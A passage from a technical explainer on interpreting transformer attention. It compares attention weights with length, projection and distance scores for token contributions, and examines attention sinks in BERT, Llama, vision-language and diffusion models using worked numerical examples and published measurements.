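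Effective attention, another way to correct the weights, gives a similar result for [SEP] but not for [CLS]. When a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT-base), some changes to the weights don't change the head's output at all. Effective attention removes the part of the weights that has no effect for this reason. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) applied it to the [CLS] position in BERT's last layer. The scores for [SEP] and punctuation fell, while those for [CLS] hardly changed. The two methods can disagree because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly, so a token with a short projected value can keep a high score. Kobayashi and colleagues note that in short texts, effective attention is identical to the ordinary weights.

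How much attention [SEP] receives also depends on the kind of text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very low attention weights on both [CLS] and [SEP] when the input was program code.

### Common words

Periods, commas and separators are very frequent, so Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether frequency also affects the projected values of other words. They reconstructed BERT's training data, ranked its vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces from most to least frequent, and averaged each token's weight and the length of its projected value over all 144 heads.

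Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the projected value but at only 0.06 with the attention weight. Common words thus tend to have short projected values, but they don't get noticeably smaller weights. Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight, so among the remaining tokens, rarer words tend to get slightly larger weights.

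Kobayashi and colleagues consider this sensible, since very common words carry little information for predicting hidden words. It also means that in a heatmap, words such as "the" and "of" will tend to look more important than they are. But the averages cover all heads, and individual heads may treat common words quite differently.

### A test on word alignment

The results for BERT show that weights and lengths differ, but they do not show which is the better guide to what a model does. To compare them against an outside standard, Kobayashi and colleagues used word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation with the word it translates. They trained transformers to translate German into English on proceedings of the European Parliament and fed them sentences that already had reference alignments.

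This test uses attention from the decoder to the encoder. The query comes from the English sentence and the source tokens from the German one, but the output is the same kind of sum. The test pairs each English word with the German word that has either the largest attention weight or the longest contribution, measured on the layer's token totals.

At each position, the decoder takes in one English word and produces the next, so the German word could match either one. When the decoder takes in "a" and produces "student", the German word could be "ein" (for "a") or "Schüler" (for "student"). Kobayashi and colleagues tried both. This table gives the best layer's alignment error rate (lower is better), averaged over five training runs, for models with four and eight heads per layer.

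| English word to match | Heads | By attention weight | By contribution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input word | 4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Input word | 8 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| Output word | 4 | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Output word | 8 | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Length did better in all four comparisons. With the input word, its error rates were slightly below the 28.4 of fast_align but above the 21.0 of GIZA++, both programs designed for word alignment. In the four-head model, however, switching from the output word to the input word reduced the error more than switching from weight to length. The change of word reduced it by 17.9 points when using weights, while the change to length reduced it by 4.8 points for the input word and 6.3 for the output word. Earlier studies had concluded that attention weights give noisy alignments, but much of that noise may come from the choice of word.

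The weights also varied more between training runs than the lengths did. In the eight-head model with the input word, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for weights and 1.9 for lengths.

Finding the best layer normally requires reference alignments, which someone using this method in practice would not have. Choosing the layer whose contributions are longest on average partly solves this problem. In the eight-head model, this rule gave an error rate of 26.5 for the input word, almost as low as the best layer's, but 83.7 for the output word.

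The translation models also gave large weights to the marker at the end of the German sentence, but its contributions were short vectors. This resembles what happens with [SEP] in BERT and is one reason why the lengths of the contributions give cleaner alignments than the weights do.

A more basic limitation of the test is that a reference alignment records which words correspond in meaning, not which words the model used. A translation model may well use a neighbouring word to determine a verb ending, and the test would count that as an error. Better alignments make length the more plausible score, but they are only indirect evidence that it reflects how much the model used each word.

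### What these models leave open

The main measurements come from BERT-base before fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular task. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of BERT research, reports that fine-tuned models can give large weights to [CLS] and [SEP], depending on the task. Kobayashi and colleagues left fine-tuned models for future work, so we can't tell from their figures whether the projected values of these markers stay short after fine-tuning. This matters most for [CLS], because classifiers make their predictions from its final vector.

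The survey also reports that most of the heads that matter most to BERT's performance show no pattern that people could readily interpret, even after the scores are corrected for length.

Later parts of a layer can also change what attention adds. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to feed-forward layers in both encoders and decoders, and found that these layers and the components around them tend to cancel each other's effects. A long contribution vector therefore may not lastingly change the residual stream.

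Decoders such as Llama have no value biases to cancel, so a short projected value has to come from the input vector and the head's matrices alone. They also have no [SEP], and the token with the largest weight is often the first one in the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) notes that delimiter tokens can also attract unusually large weights in large language models, and describes heads in Llama 2 that are active on some inputs and dormant on others.

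## Measuring a contribution by length, direction or distance

A contribution vector has as many entries as the residual stream (768 in BERT-base), so researchers must reduce each vector to a single number to rank tokens or colour a heatmap. They have used its length, its projection onto the layer's output, and its distance from that output. In head 1 of the worked example, all three measures give 17 percent to A, 63 percent to B and 20 percent to C, because every contribution vector points the same way. For the whole layer, the measures give very different results because the vectors point in different directions.

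### Length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed value-weighted attention, which scores a token by the length of its contribution vector, α‖f(x)‖. Dividing this length by the sum of the lengths for all tokens gives the token's share. In the example, the total contribution vectors of A, B and C have lengths of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.51, which give shares of 28, 27 and 45 percent.

The three lengths add up to 1.12, but the output's length is 0.52 because A and C partly cancel, so the lengths are not shares of the output. Length also does not show whether a token adds to the output or partly cancels it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine between a projected value and the output averaged about 0.012. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) A long contribution vector can therefore point almost anywhere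 relative to the output.

With several heads, the result also depends on whether we add the heads' vectors before or after taking lengths. The two calculations satisfy

‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖ ≤ Σ_h α_ij^h ‖f^h(x_j)‖

and are equal only when the token's vectors from the different heads all point the same way. If two heads add (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0) from the same token, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.6. In the example, taking lengths first raises A from 0.31 to 0.38 and C from 0.51 to 0.595. B stays at 0.30 because it contributes through only one head. The shares become 30, 24 and 47 percent.

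The left side measures what a token adds to the residual stream through the whole layer. The right side also counts the parts of the heads' contributions that cancel when added together. Kobayashi and colleagues used the left side to match words in translation, but they added up the heads' average lengths to find the layer with the longest contributions. Anyone comparing value-weighted attention between papers needs to check which calculation each one used.

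It also matters where in the head the length is measured. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) cites Kobayashi and colleagues as the motivation for its whole-head score, but that score is the length of each head's result z_i^h before the output matrix, averaged over the text. We saw earlier that lengths at this point have no fixed meaning, because W_V^h and W_O^h can change together without affecting the output. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that the same freedom exists before any linear layer and covers every invertible matrix, not only rescaling. Such a change can reverse which of two vectors is longer. The narrative study also measured each head's causal effect by setting its result to zero, and that test does not have this problem.

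### Projection onto the output

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far each contribution vector extends along the direction of the output. They call this a contribution weight, but the name projection share is harder to confuse with an attention weight. Leaving the output bias out of o_i, it is

c_ij^h = ⟨o_i, α_ij^h f^h(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product of a and b. Writing the dot product in terms of lengths and the cosine gives

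c_ij^h = α_ij^h × (‖f^h(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, f^h(x_j))

The projection share is therefore the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the projected value, and the projected value's alignment with the output. The share is positive if the token lengthens the output, negative if the token shortens it, and zero if the token's contribution vector is at right angles to the output. The shares sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, because the contribution vectors sum to o_i and ⟨o_i, o_i⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = 1.

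In the example, the output is (0.475, −0.2), with a squared length of 0.2656. A's token total is (0.08, 0.3), so its projection share is (0.08 × 0.475 − 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.2656, or −8 percent. B's share is 54 percent and C's is 55 percent. Adding the heads before or after scoring gives the same result here. For example, C's share is 17 percent through head 1 and 38 percent through head 2, which add up to 55 percent.

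Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a single-head version, which uses the head's output instead of the layer's. These shares sum to 1 within each head, so adding them across heads would count a head with a tiny output as much as one with a large output.

The single-head version also gives extreme shares when contributions nearly cancel. In head 2, A adds 0.3 and C subtracts 0.5, which leaves −0.2, so A's share of the output is −1.5 and C's is 2.5. If C subtracted 0.31 instead, the output would be −0.01 and the shares would be −30 and 31. Both sets of shares are arithmetically correct, but they reflect the small denominator far more than the size of either vector. With the original values, projecting onto the layer's output gives more moderate shares through this head, −0.23 for A and 0.38 for C, because head 1 makes the layer's output longer. These shares can also become extreme if the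 heads' outputs nearly cancel.

A token with a small projection share can also greatly change the direction of the output. A's share is only −8 percent, but its token total is about 98 degrees from the output, so nearly all of its length is perpendicular to the output. Subtracting A's vector and leaving the others unchanged gives (0.395, −0.5), which points 29 degrees away from the original output. The projection share leaves out the perpendicular parts of the contribution vectors, which always sum to zero over all the vectors. Whether leaving them out is reasonable depends on which directions later layers use.

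### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, score a token by how close its vector lies to the output. Their output is that of the whole attention block in models such as BERT, which includes the residual stream and the normalisation that follows:

y_i = LN(x_i + o_i)

Once we fix the standard deviation at the value the model computed, layer normalisation is linear apart from its constant β. The output y_i therefore also splits into one vector per token, T_i(x_j), plus a constant. T_i(x_j) is the token's total over the heads after normalisation. For the query position's own token, it also includes the residual stream x_i. The score is

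d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

score_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Since ‖y_i‖₁ is the distance from the output to the zero vector, a token gets a positive score only if its vector is closer to the output than zero is.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for replacing ordinary length. First, the block's outputs for different tokens all point in similar directions, whereas the T_i(x_j) are much more spread out, especially in the first layers, so a score that ignores direction misses a lot of information. Second, a few entries of the vectors are far larger than the rest. Ordinary length squares every entry, which gives these few even more influence, and using absolute values instead limits that influence.

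To compare the scores on the worked example, we can leave out the residual stream and the normalisation. The absolute values of the output's entries sum to 0.675, and the distances from the output are 0.895 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.68 for C. Only B's distance is below 0.675, so B gets 100 percent. C's distance is 0.005 too large, although C has the longest contribution vector and the largest projection share. C's second entry is −0.5 and the output's is −0.2, so they differ by 0.3, while the output's entry is only 0.2 from zero.

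A token scores zero if it points directly against the output, or if it points the same way but is at least twice as long as the output. A token at right angles to the output can score zero or higher, depending on its individual entries. In head 2 alone, all three tokens would score zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. This is unlikely in the full version, because the residual stream usually places the query position's own token close to the output. If C were the query token and we added its input vector, (1, −1), to the sum, the scores would be 0 for A, 13 percent for B and 87 percent for C.

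Adding absolute values also makes the score depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the example's axes by 45 degrees leaves every length, dot product and projection share the same, but it raises C's distance score from 0 to 26 percent and lowers B's to 74 percent. In a model with RMSNorm, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to keep the predictions the same. In trained models, though, unusually large entries tend to fall on particular axes, which is why Ferrando and colleagues chose this measure.

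Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe the distance score as the distance between the output and the projected value, leaving out the attention weight, residual stream and normalisation. They object that distance cannot distinguish tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. This is true of their version, but the original formula removes directly opposing tokens by setting their scores to zero. Their other objection, that distances do not split the output into parts, holds for both versions. The original scores sum to 1 only because the formula divides by their total.

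### The scores side by side

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, averaged over heads | 55% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Length, heads added first | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| Length, lengths added over heads | 30% | 24% | 47% |
| Projection share | −8% | 54% | 55% |
| Distance, attention sum only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A has by far the largest average weight, the second-longest vector and a slightly negative projection share. C ranks first by length and, narrowly, by projection, but scores zero by distance. The example is small and A and C oppose each other strongly in head 2, so the measures disagree more here than we should expect for most positions in a real model.

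Length measures how large a vector a token adds, projection measures how much it adds along the output's direction, and distance measures how closely its vector resembles the output. Ferrando and colleagues also tested their score by removing tokens, as did Cunningham and Muça Cirone, and each group's tests favoured its own score.

### Why zero is a choice

All of these scores treat a token with a projected value of zero as contributing nothing. But the earlier choice of where to count the value bias is one case of a wider freedom, which exists even in models without biases. For any constant vector c,

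Σ_j α_ij f(x_j) = Σ_j α_ij (f(x_j) + c) − c

If we add a constant vector c to every projected value and subtract c from the output bias, all the contribution vectors change, but the layer's output stays the same for every text.

Suppose we add 1 to every value in head 1 of the example and subtract 1 from the first entry of the output bias. The values of A, B and C become 1.1, 3 and 2.9. Multiplying them by the weights gives contributions of 0.88, 0.45 and 0.145, which add up to 1.475, and the bias brings the total back to 0.475. A's contribution rises from 0.08 to 0.88, making it the largest instead of the smallest. Its projection share within the head rises from 17 to 185 percent, and the bias accounts for −211 percent.

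Adding 100 instead of 1 would give length shares of about 80, 15 and 5 percent, which are almost exactly the attention weights. The larger the constant, the less the differences between the tokens' values affect the shares. Whether A's contribution counts as small therefore depends on the zero point that the original parameters happen to give.

Training can also move the zero point. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) and *BEFT* (2025) both derive that a value bias, like an output bias, only adds a constant to the output. *BEFT* studies fine-tuning that trains only bias terms. In that setting, training the same model through either its value biases or its output biases could produce two models with identical outputs but different token contributions.

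Software can also set the zero point without the user noticing. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, can move value biases into the output biases, according to its documentation (*transformer_lens.weight_processing module*). Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside f(x), so their lengths would differ from those measured on the same BERT model after this step.

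The layer's output doesn't determine which zero point is right, because summing over source tokens makes any two sets of contributions with the same total indistinguishable from then on (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026). The problem also arises outside attention. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adding a constant to a network's inputs can change the explanations that several methods give. In one example, a shift based on a hand-drawn cat produced an attribution chosen in advance. The paper warns that the choice of reference point "determines all subsequent attribution", and that the effects are especially hard to spot in language models, where people cannot check the result by eye.

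### Measuring from an average

We could measure each projected value from an average instead of from zero, so that any constant added to all of them cancels out. The unweighted average of the three values in head 1 is 1.33. Measured from this average, the weighted contributions are −0.99 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.03 for C. They add up to −0.86, which is the head's output minus the average. A now has the largest effect, because its weight of 0.8 on a value near zero pulls the output well below what equal weights would give.

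The head's own output, z, can also serve as the reference point. With the value biases included in both f and z after the output matrix, each token's term is

α_ij (f(x_j) − z)

This gives −0.30 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.07 for C, which sum to zero. Each term is the rate at which the head's output changes as the token's score s_ij rises, because a higher score also reduces the other tokens' weights. Dividing the term by 1 − α_ij gives the effect of having the token in the text compared with deleting it and renormalising the weights. For A this is −1.5, which matches the earlier example, where deleting A raised the output from 0.475 to 1.975. A contributes little when measured from zero but has a large effect on the output, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go to B and C.

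None of the three published scores centres the projected values in this way. The closest published treatment appears to be by Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They compare what a head adds at a position with what it would typically add given the tokens in the text. The typical output is

Σ_t Â_t μ_t

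where μ_t is the average projected value of token type t over a large collection of text. Â_t is the average attention that this kind of query gives to that type, rescaled so that the weights for the current text sum to 1. A head's deviation is its actual output minus this prediction.

Since both sets of weights sum to 1, adding a constant to all the projected values changes the actual and predicted outputs equally and leaves the deviation alone. Adler and colleagues split the deviation into a part due to unusual attention weights and a part due to projected values that differ from their type's average. If A_t is the actual weight and μ_t′ the type's projected value in this text, one way to write the split is

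Σ_t (A_t − Â_t) μ_t + Σ_t A_t (μ_t′ − μ_t)

Adding a constant changes neither sum, but it does change the individual tokens' terms in the first sum. The method therefore gives a sound score for a head, but not necessarily for each token. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by their deviation, heads that earlier research had linked to learning from examples in the prompt ranked near the top.

The effect of centring depends on how much the value vectors have in common. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports the median cosine between pairs of value vectors, measured before the output matrix and excluding the first token. It was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.4 in Gemma models. The value vectors in Gemma therefore share a larger common component, which every token contributes in proportion to its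 attention weight. Centring would remove that component, so it would probably change token scores more in Gemma than in Llama.

Mudarisov and colleagues use their own distance measure for a different purpose. They add up the weighted value vectors of the tokens with the largest weights and check whether those tokens' vectors lie closer to the sum than other tokens' vectors do. This happened more often than with random sets of the same size, but many tokens with smaller weights were also close to the sum. They caution that the measure describes the geometry of the vectors and does not show which tokens are relevant or have a causal effect.

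### Which factors vary most in Llama

Cunningham and Muça Cirone examined how much each factor of the projection share matters in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 32 texts of up to 512 tokens from each of two datasets, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and sampled 5 million data points for each regression. They then predicted the projection share from a single factor, or from the product of two, multiplied by a fitted constant. This table gives R², the fraction of the variance in projection shares that each prediction accounts for, for all tokens after the first:

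| Predictor | FineWeb-Edu | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The attention weight is the best single predictor but accounts for less than half of the variance. Multiplying it by length, as value-weighted attention does, helps somewhat, and multiplying it by the cosine helps much more. (The first token in a text follows a very different pattern, which the next section covers.)

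The predictors are factors of the quantity they predict, so part of this result follows from the definition. The product of all three factors would give an R² of exactly 1 in any model. Only the cosine can be negative, so predictions that omit it can't separate tokens that lengthen the output from tokens that shorten it. In the regressions, differences in direction account for more of the variation in projection shares than differences in length do. This doesn't establish that the projection share is the right measure of a contribution, and a regression on distance scores could well rank the factors differently.

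The three factors are also fairly independent. Cunningham and Muça Cirone took the logarithm of each, ignoring the sign of the cosine, and found a correlation of −0.29 between attention weight and relative length, 0.15 between weight and cosine, and −0.07 between length and cosine. Tokens with larger weights tend to have somewhat shorter projected values, as [SEP] does in BERT, but the weight alone is a poor predictor of a value's length or direction. These correlations cover all positions, including the first token.

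Taking direction into account also makes the contributions more concentrated. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used entropy, which is higher for more even scores, to measure how widely each head spreads its scores. With the first token left out, the average entropy was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for value-weighted attention and 2.27 for the absolute projection shares. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 14, 13 and 10 tokens. A heatmap of attention weights would therefore tend to show contributions from more tokens than a heatmap of projection shares for the same head.

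## Attention sinks in current language models

An attention sink is a token that receives large attention weights from many positions although it carries little content. In Llama and similar decoders, the first token usually receives the most attention. In many models, this token is a start marker with no content of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, credits Xiao and colleagues (2023) with first identifying sinks in decoders. The [SEP] token in BERT is an earlier example.

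### Why the softmax leads to sinks

The usual explanation is the same as for [SEP]: a head's weights must sum to 1 even where no token suits its function, and the spare weight changes the output least on a token with a short projected value. Because the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, a head without biases satisfies

‖Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose the sink's projected value has length 0.1 and every other token's has length 1. If the sink's weight is 0.95, the head's output can be no longer than 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. If the weight is 0.7, the limit is 0.37, with 0.30 coming from the other tokens. A short sink value therefore guarantees a near-zero output only when the sink's weight is close to 1.

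A head could also produce a short output by spreading its weight evenly so that the values partly cancel, but this works poorly if the values share a direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found an average cosine of about 0.2 between the projected values of tokens after the first. The average of 100 unit vectors with that cosine has a length of 0.46, compared with 0.1 if they were all at right angles.

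### How a sink forms

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, counted the heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention, using texts of up to 64 tokens. They then removed the start marker, so that an ordinary word came first. This table gives the percentage of heads above the threshold:

| Model | With start marker | Without it | Without it, third layer onwards |
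|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In Llama, whatever token comes first becomes a sink within two layers. Peng and colleagues trace this to the first attention layer, where the first position can attend only to itself and so receives a single unmixed value. Later positions receive averages of several values, and these averages tend to be shorter vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B without the marker, the length of this layer's output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 sixty-four positions later. The feed-forward layers amplify the difference, and the first position ends up with a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction in every text. Llama normalises before each attention layer, so later heads receive almost the same input from this position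 in every text and compute almost the same key and projected value from it.

Mistral-7B has an attention sink only when the input includes the start marker. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which lets each position attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The first token was often outside the window, so the model did not learn to form a sink from position alone.

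Sinks also occur among image tokens in models that take both images and text. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten such models and found that the image sinks' keys point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. In four models, they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens at one layer. Those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9 percent when they were given random keys of the same length. The edit didn't change the tokens' values, so it changed how much weight they received but not what each unit of weight added to the output.

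### How much the first token contributes

Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged three scores for the first token over all layers, heads and query positions, using educational web pages:

| Score for the first token | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Projection share | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

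In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention but has an average projection share of 14 percent. The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, which is unlikely for two different models, so one set may be a copying error. The paper's text gives the same figures for the 8B model. It also states that taking direction into account lowers the first token's score further than length alone does, but in the 1B model doing so raises the score from 0.147 to 0.243.

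Projection shares can be negative, so the first token could lengthen the output in some heads and shorten it in others, and the average could still be 0.142. We therefore can't infer from the average how large the token's contribution is in a typical head.

The first token also differs from the rest in the regressions on projection share. Its attention weight alone accounts for 8 percent of the variance, its cosine with the output for 52 percent, and the product of cosine and relative length for 73 percent. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that its contribution is independent of its attention weight. This conclusion is too strong, because the projection share is by definition proportional to the weight. More likely, the weight explains little of the variance because it is high in most heads and varies less than the direction of the token's value. Including the first token in the regression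 over all tokens reduces the variance explained by attention weight from 45 percent to 5.5 percent.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured value vectors before multiplication by the output matrix in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the usual value vector in the same head, and its median cosine with the other tokens' value vectors was about −0.1 to −0.2. In about 60 percent of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B, the sink was the token that most often had the longest attention-weighted value vector across positions.

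These two results are compatible because a sink can contribute far less than its weight suggests and still contribute more than any other single token. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.7 and a value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07. An ordinary token with a value of length 1 needs a weight of at least 0.07 to match it, and the remaining weight of 0.3 is enough for only four such tokens.

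### Sinks among image tokens

For the image sinks, Zhang and colleagues compared attention with length at the layer where the sinks are strongest. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its even share of the attention within the image and lay outside the object that the question was about. The last two columns give the length of the sinks' contribution divided by the length of the head's whole output, first for the image sinks and then for the text sink:

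| Model | Image sinks' share of in-image attention | Image sinks' relative length | Text sink's relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the first four models, the image sinks receive 29 to 77 percent of the in-image attention but contribute only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens. Subtracting their contribution barely changes the output's direction (the cosine similarity between the two versions is at least 0.98).

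The gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first column covers only attention to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink takes 74 percent of the question's attention. If that holds at the layer in the table, the image sinks get at most 18 percent of the total weight (0.70 × 0.26), compared with 11 percent of the output's length. The text sink contributes substantially to the output in these models. Its value vector is short, but when it takes most of the weight, the whole output is short too, and its contribution can be half as long as that output or more.

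Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, and in these layers the question tokens are too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary length. Their contribution is at least as long as the whole output because other contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting it leaves an output whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.02 to 0.67.

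Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Between 37 and 49 percent of the question's attention moved to the text before the image, and the strongest image token received a third to a fifth of its former weight. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, so the test changed two things at once. Even so, the measurements show that a heatmap can have the same bright spots in Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL although the corresponding tokens contribute very different amounts.

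Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also argue that some sinks have long value vectors. They trained a classifier to detect false answers from the largest amounts of attention that tokens receive in each head. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier's most important features coincided with larger differences in the length of the attention output between false and correct answers. This evidence is less clear than the evidence from Gemma-4. It is indirect, because output length also depends on every other token, and they note that it does not establish a cause. Their method also selects the most-attended tokens in each head regardless of content, so some of its "sinks" may be ordinary words that contribute a lot.

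### The dispute over what sinks do

The simplest account of sinks is that they hold weight a head doesn't need, which fits the short values and the way the softmax works. Even so, a head with a strong sink isn't necessarily idle. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Removing one head with an average sink weight of 0.76 raised accuracy by 1.36 percent, while removing another with a sink weight of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91 percent. Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value has a function of its own. An average sink weight can't distinguish this from another possibility, that the second head is idle at most positions and does something important at the few where it attends elsewhere.

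Setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero removed the sink pattern, and accuracy on one video test fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent. We should expect this drop if heads need a token that can take attention weight while adding little to their output, because without the sink that weight goes to other tokens with longer value vectors.

According to *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Barbero and colleagues (2025) explain why attention sinks would be useful. Every attention layer adds a mixture of other tokens' values to each position, and after many layers the positions could lose what distinguishes them. Putting weight on a token with a short value vector slows this mixing. Barbero and colleagues' evidence includes large drops in performance after removing the start marker, especially with long texts.

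Measurements by Peng and colleagues complicate this evidence. Removing the marker raised the prediction error (cross-entropy) of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.66 to 2.79, but the sink was back by the third layer, so a lasting loss of the sink cannot explain the increase. In Mistral-7B, the sink disappeared and the error fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. However, their texts had at most 64 tokens, and the mixing account predicts the most damage in long texts.

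*One Token Is Enough* studies diffusion language models, which fill in many hidden tokens at once over several steps. Every position can attend to every other, so there is no natural first token to serve as a sink, and the sink moves from step to step. Sinks still have short value vectors, with an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.60 and 7.79 for other tokens. The paper also tests a special token that attends only to itself but that all other tokens can attend to. Adding it raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 35.2 to 48.9. A fixed sink evidently helps these models, but the result fits both the resting-place account and the mixing account.

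Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the attention sink at the first token cancels the combined contribution of the many irrelevant tokens to which a head gives small weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projected values of tokens other than the first tend to point in a common direction, so these small contributions would add up. The first token's projected value has an average cosine of about −0.2 to those of the other tokens.

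### Testing the suppression account

If the sink only had to be short, one might expect a head's output to be shortest when the sink takes all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone find instead that in Llama-3.1-8B the output can be shortest at a sink weight well below 1, and illustrate this with a plot of one head. They explain it with a quadratic. Let a be the sink's weight and s the length of its projected value. Let κ be the length of the average of the other tokens' projected values, using their attention weights rescaled to sum to 1, and let γ be the dot product of that average with the sink's value. Then

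‖o‖² = a²s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²

For a single position this is exact. The approximation lies in treating κ and γ as constant for a head, however it divides the rest of its weight. The output is shortest at

a = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²)

as long as this is no greater than 1.

If a sink value has length 0.3 and the other tokens' average value has length 1, with a cosine of −0.2 between them (γ = −0.06), the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.88. Its length is then 0.27, compared with 0.30 at a weight of 1. If the two vectors were at right angles, the output would be shortest at a weight of 0.92, with a length of 0.29. With a cosine of +0.2, it would be shortest at 0.97. The weight that gives the shortest output reaches 1 only when the cosine is at least s/κ, which is 0.3 here. An output that is shortest at a weight below 1 is therefore not evidence that the sink opposes the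 other tokens.

Opposition can still reduce the minimum output length, and the effect is larger when the head averages over many tokens. The paper's main text describes κ as the average length of the other values, but the appendix fits it to the length of their average, which is shorter because the values partly cancel. With ten equally weighted values of length 1 and cosines of 0.2 to one another, κ is 0.53. If each also has a cosine of −0.2 to the sink, the shortest output has a length of 0.21, at a sink weight of 0.69. Without opposition, the shortest output would have a length of 0.26, at a sink weight of 0.76.

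Even at the minimum, the output is longer with the sink's vector than without it. In the first example, when the sink's weight is 0.88, the other tokens' contributions sum to a vector of length 0.12. The sink cancels 0.05 of this length but adds 0.26 at right angles to it. "Suppression" here can therefore only mean cancelling part of the output along the other tokens' common direction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone drew a cone, centered on the common direction, that contains 90 percent of the other tokens' values. Short head outputs lay outside the cone, but moved inside it when they set the sink's value to zero. Geometry almost guarantees this move, because attention weights are never negative and adding vectors from inside such a cone with positive weights always gives a vector inside it. The result shows that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but not that the change is useful.

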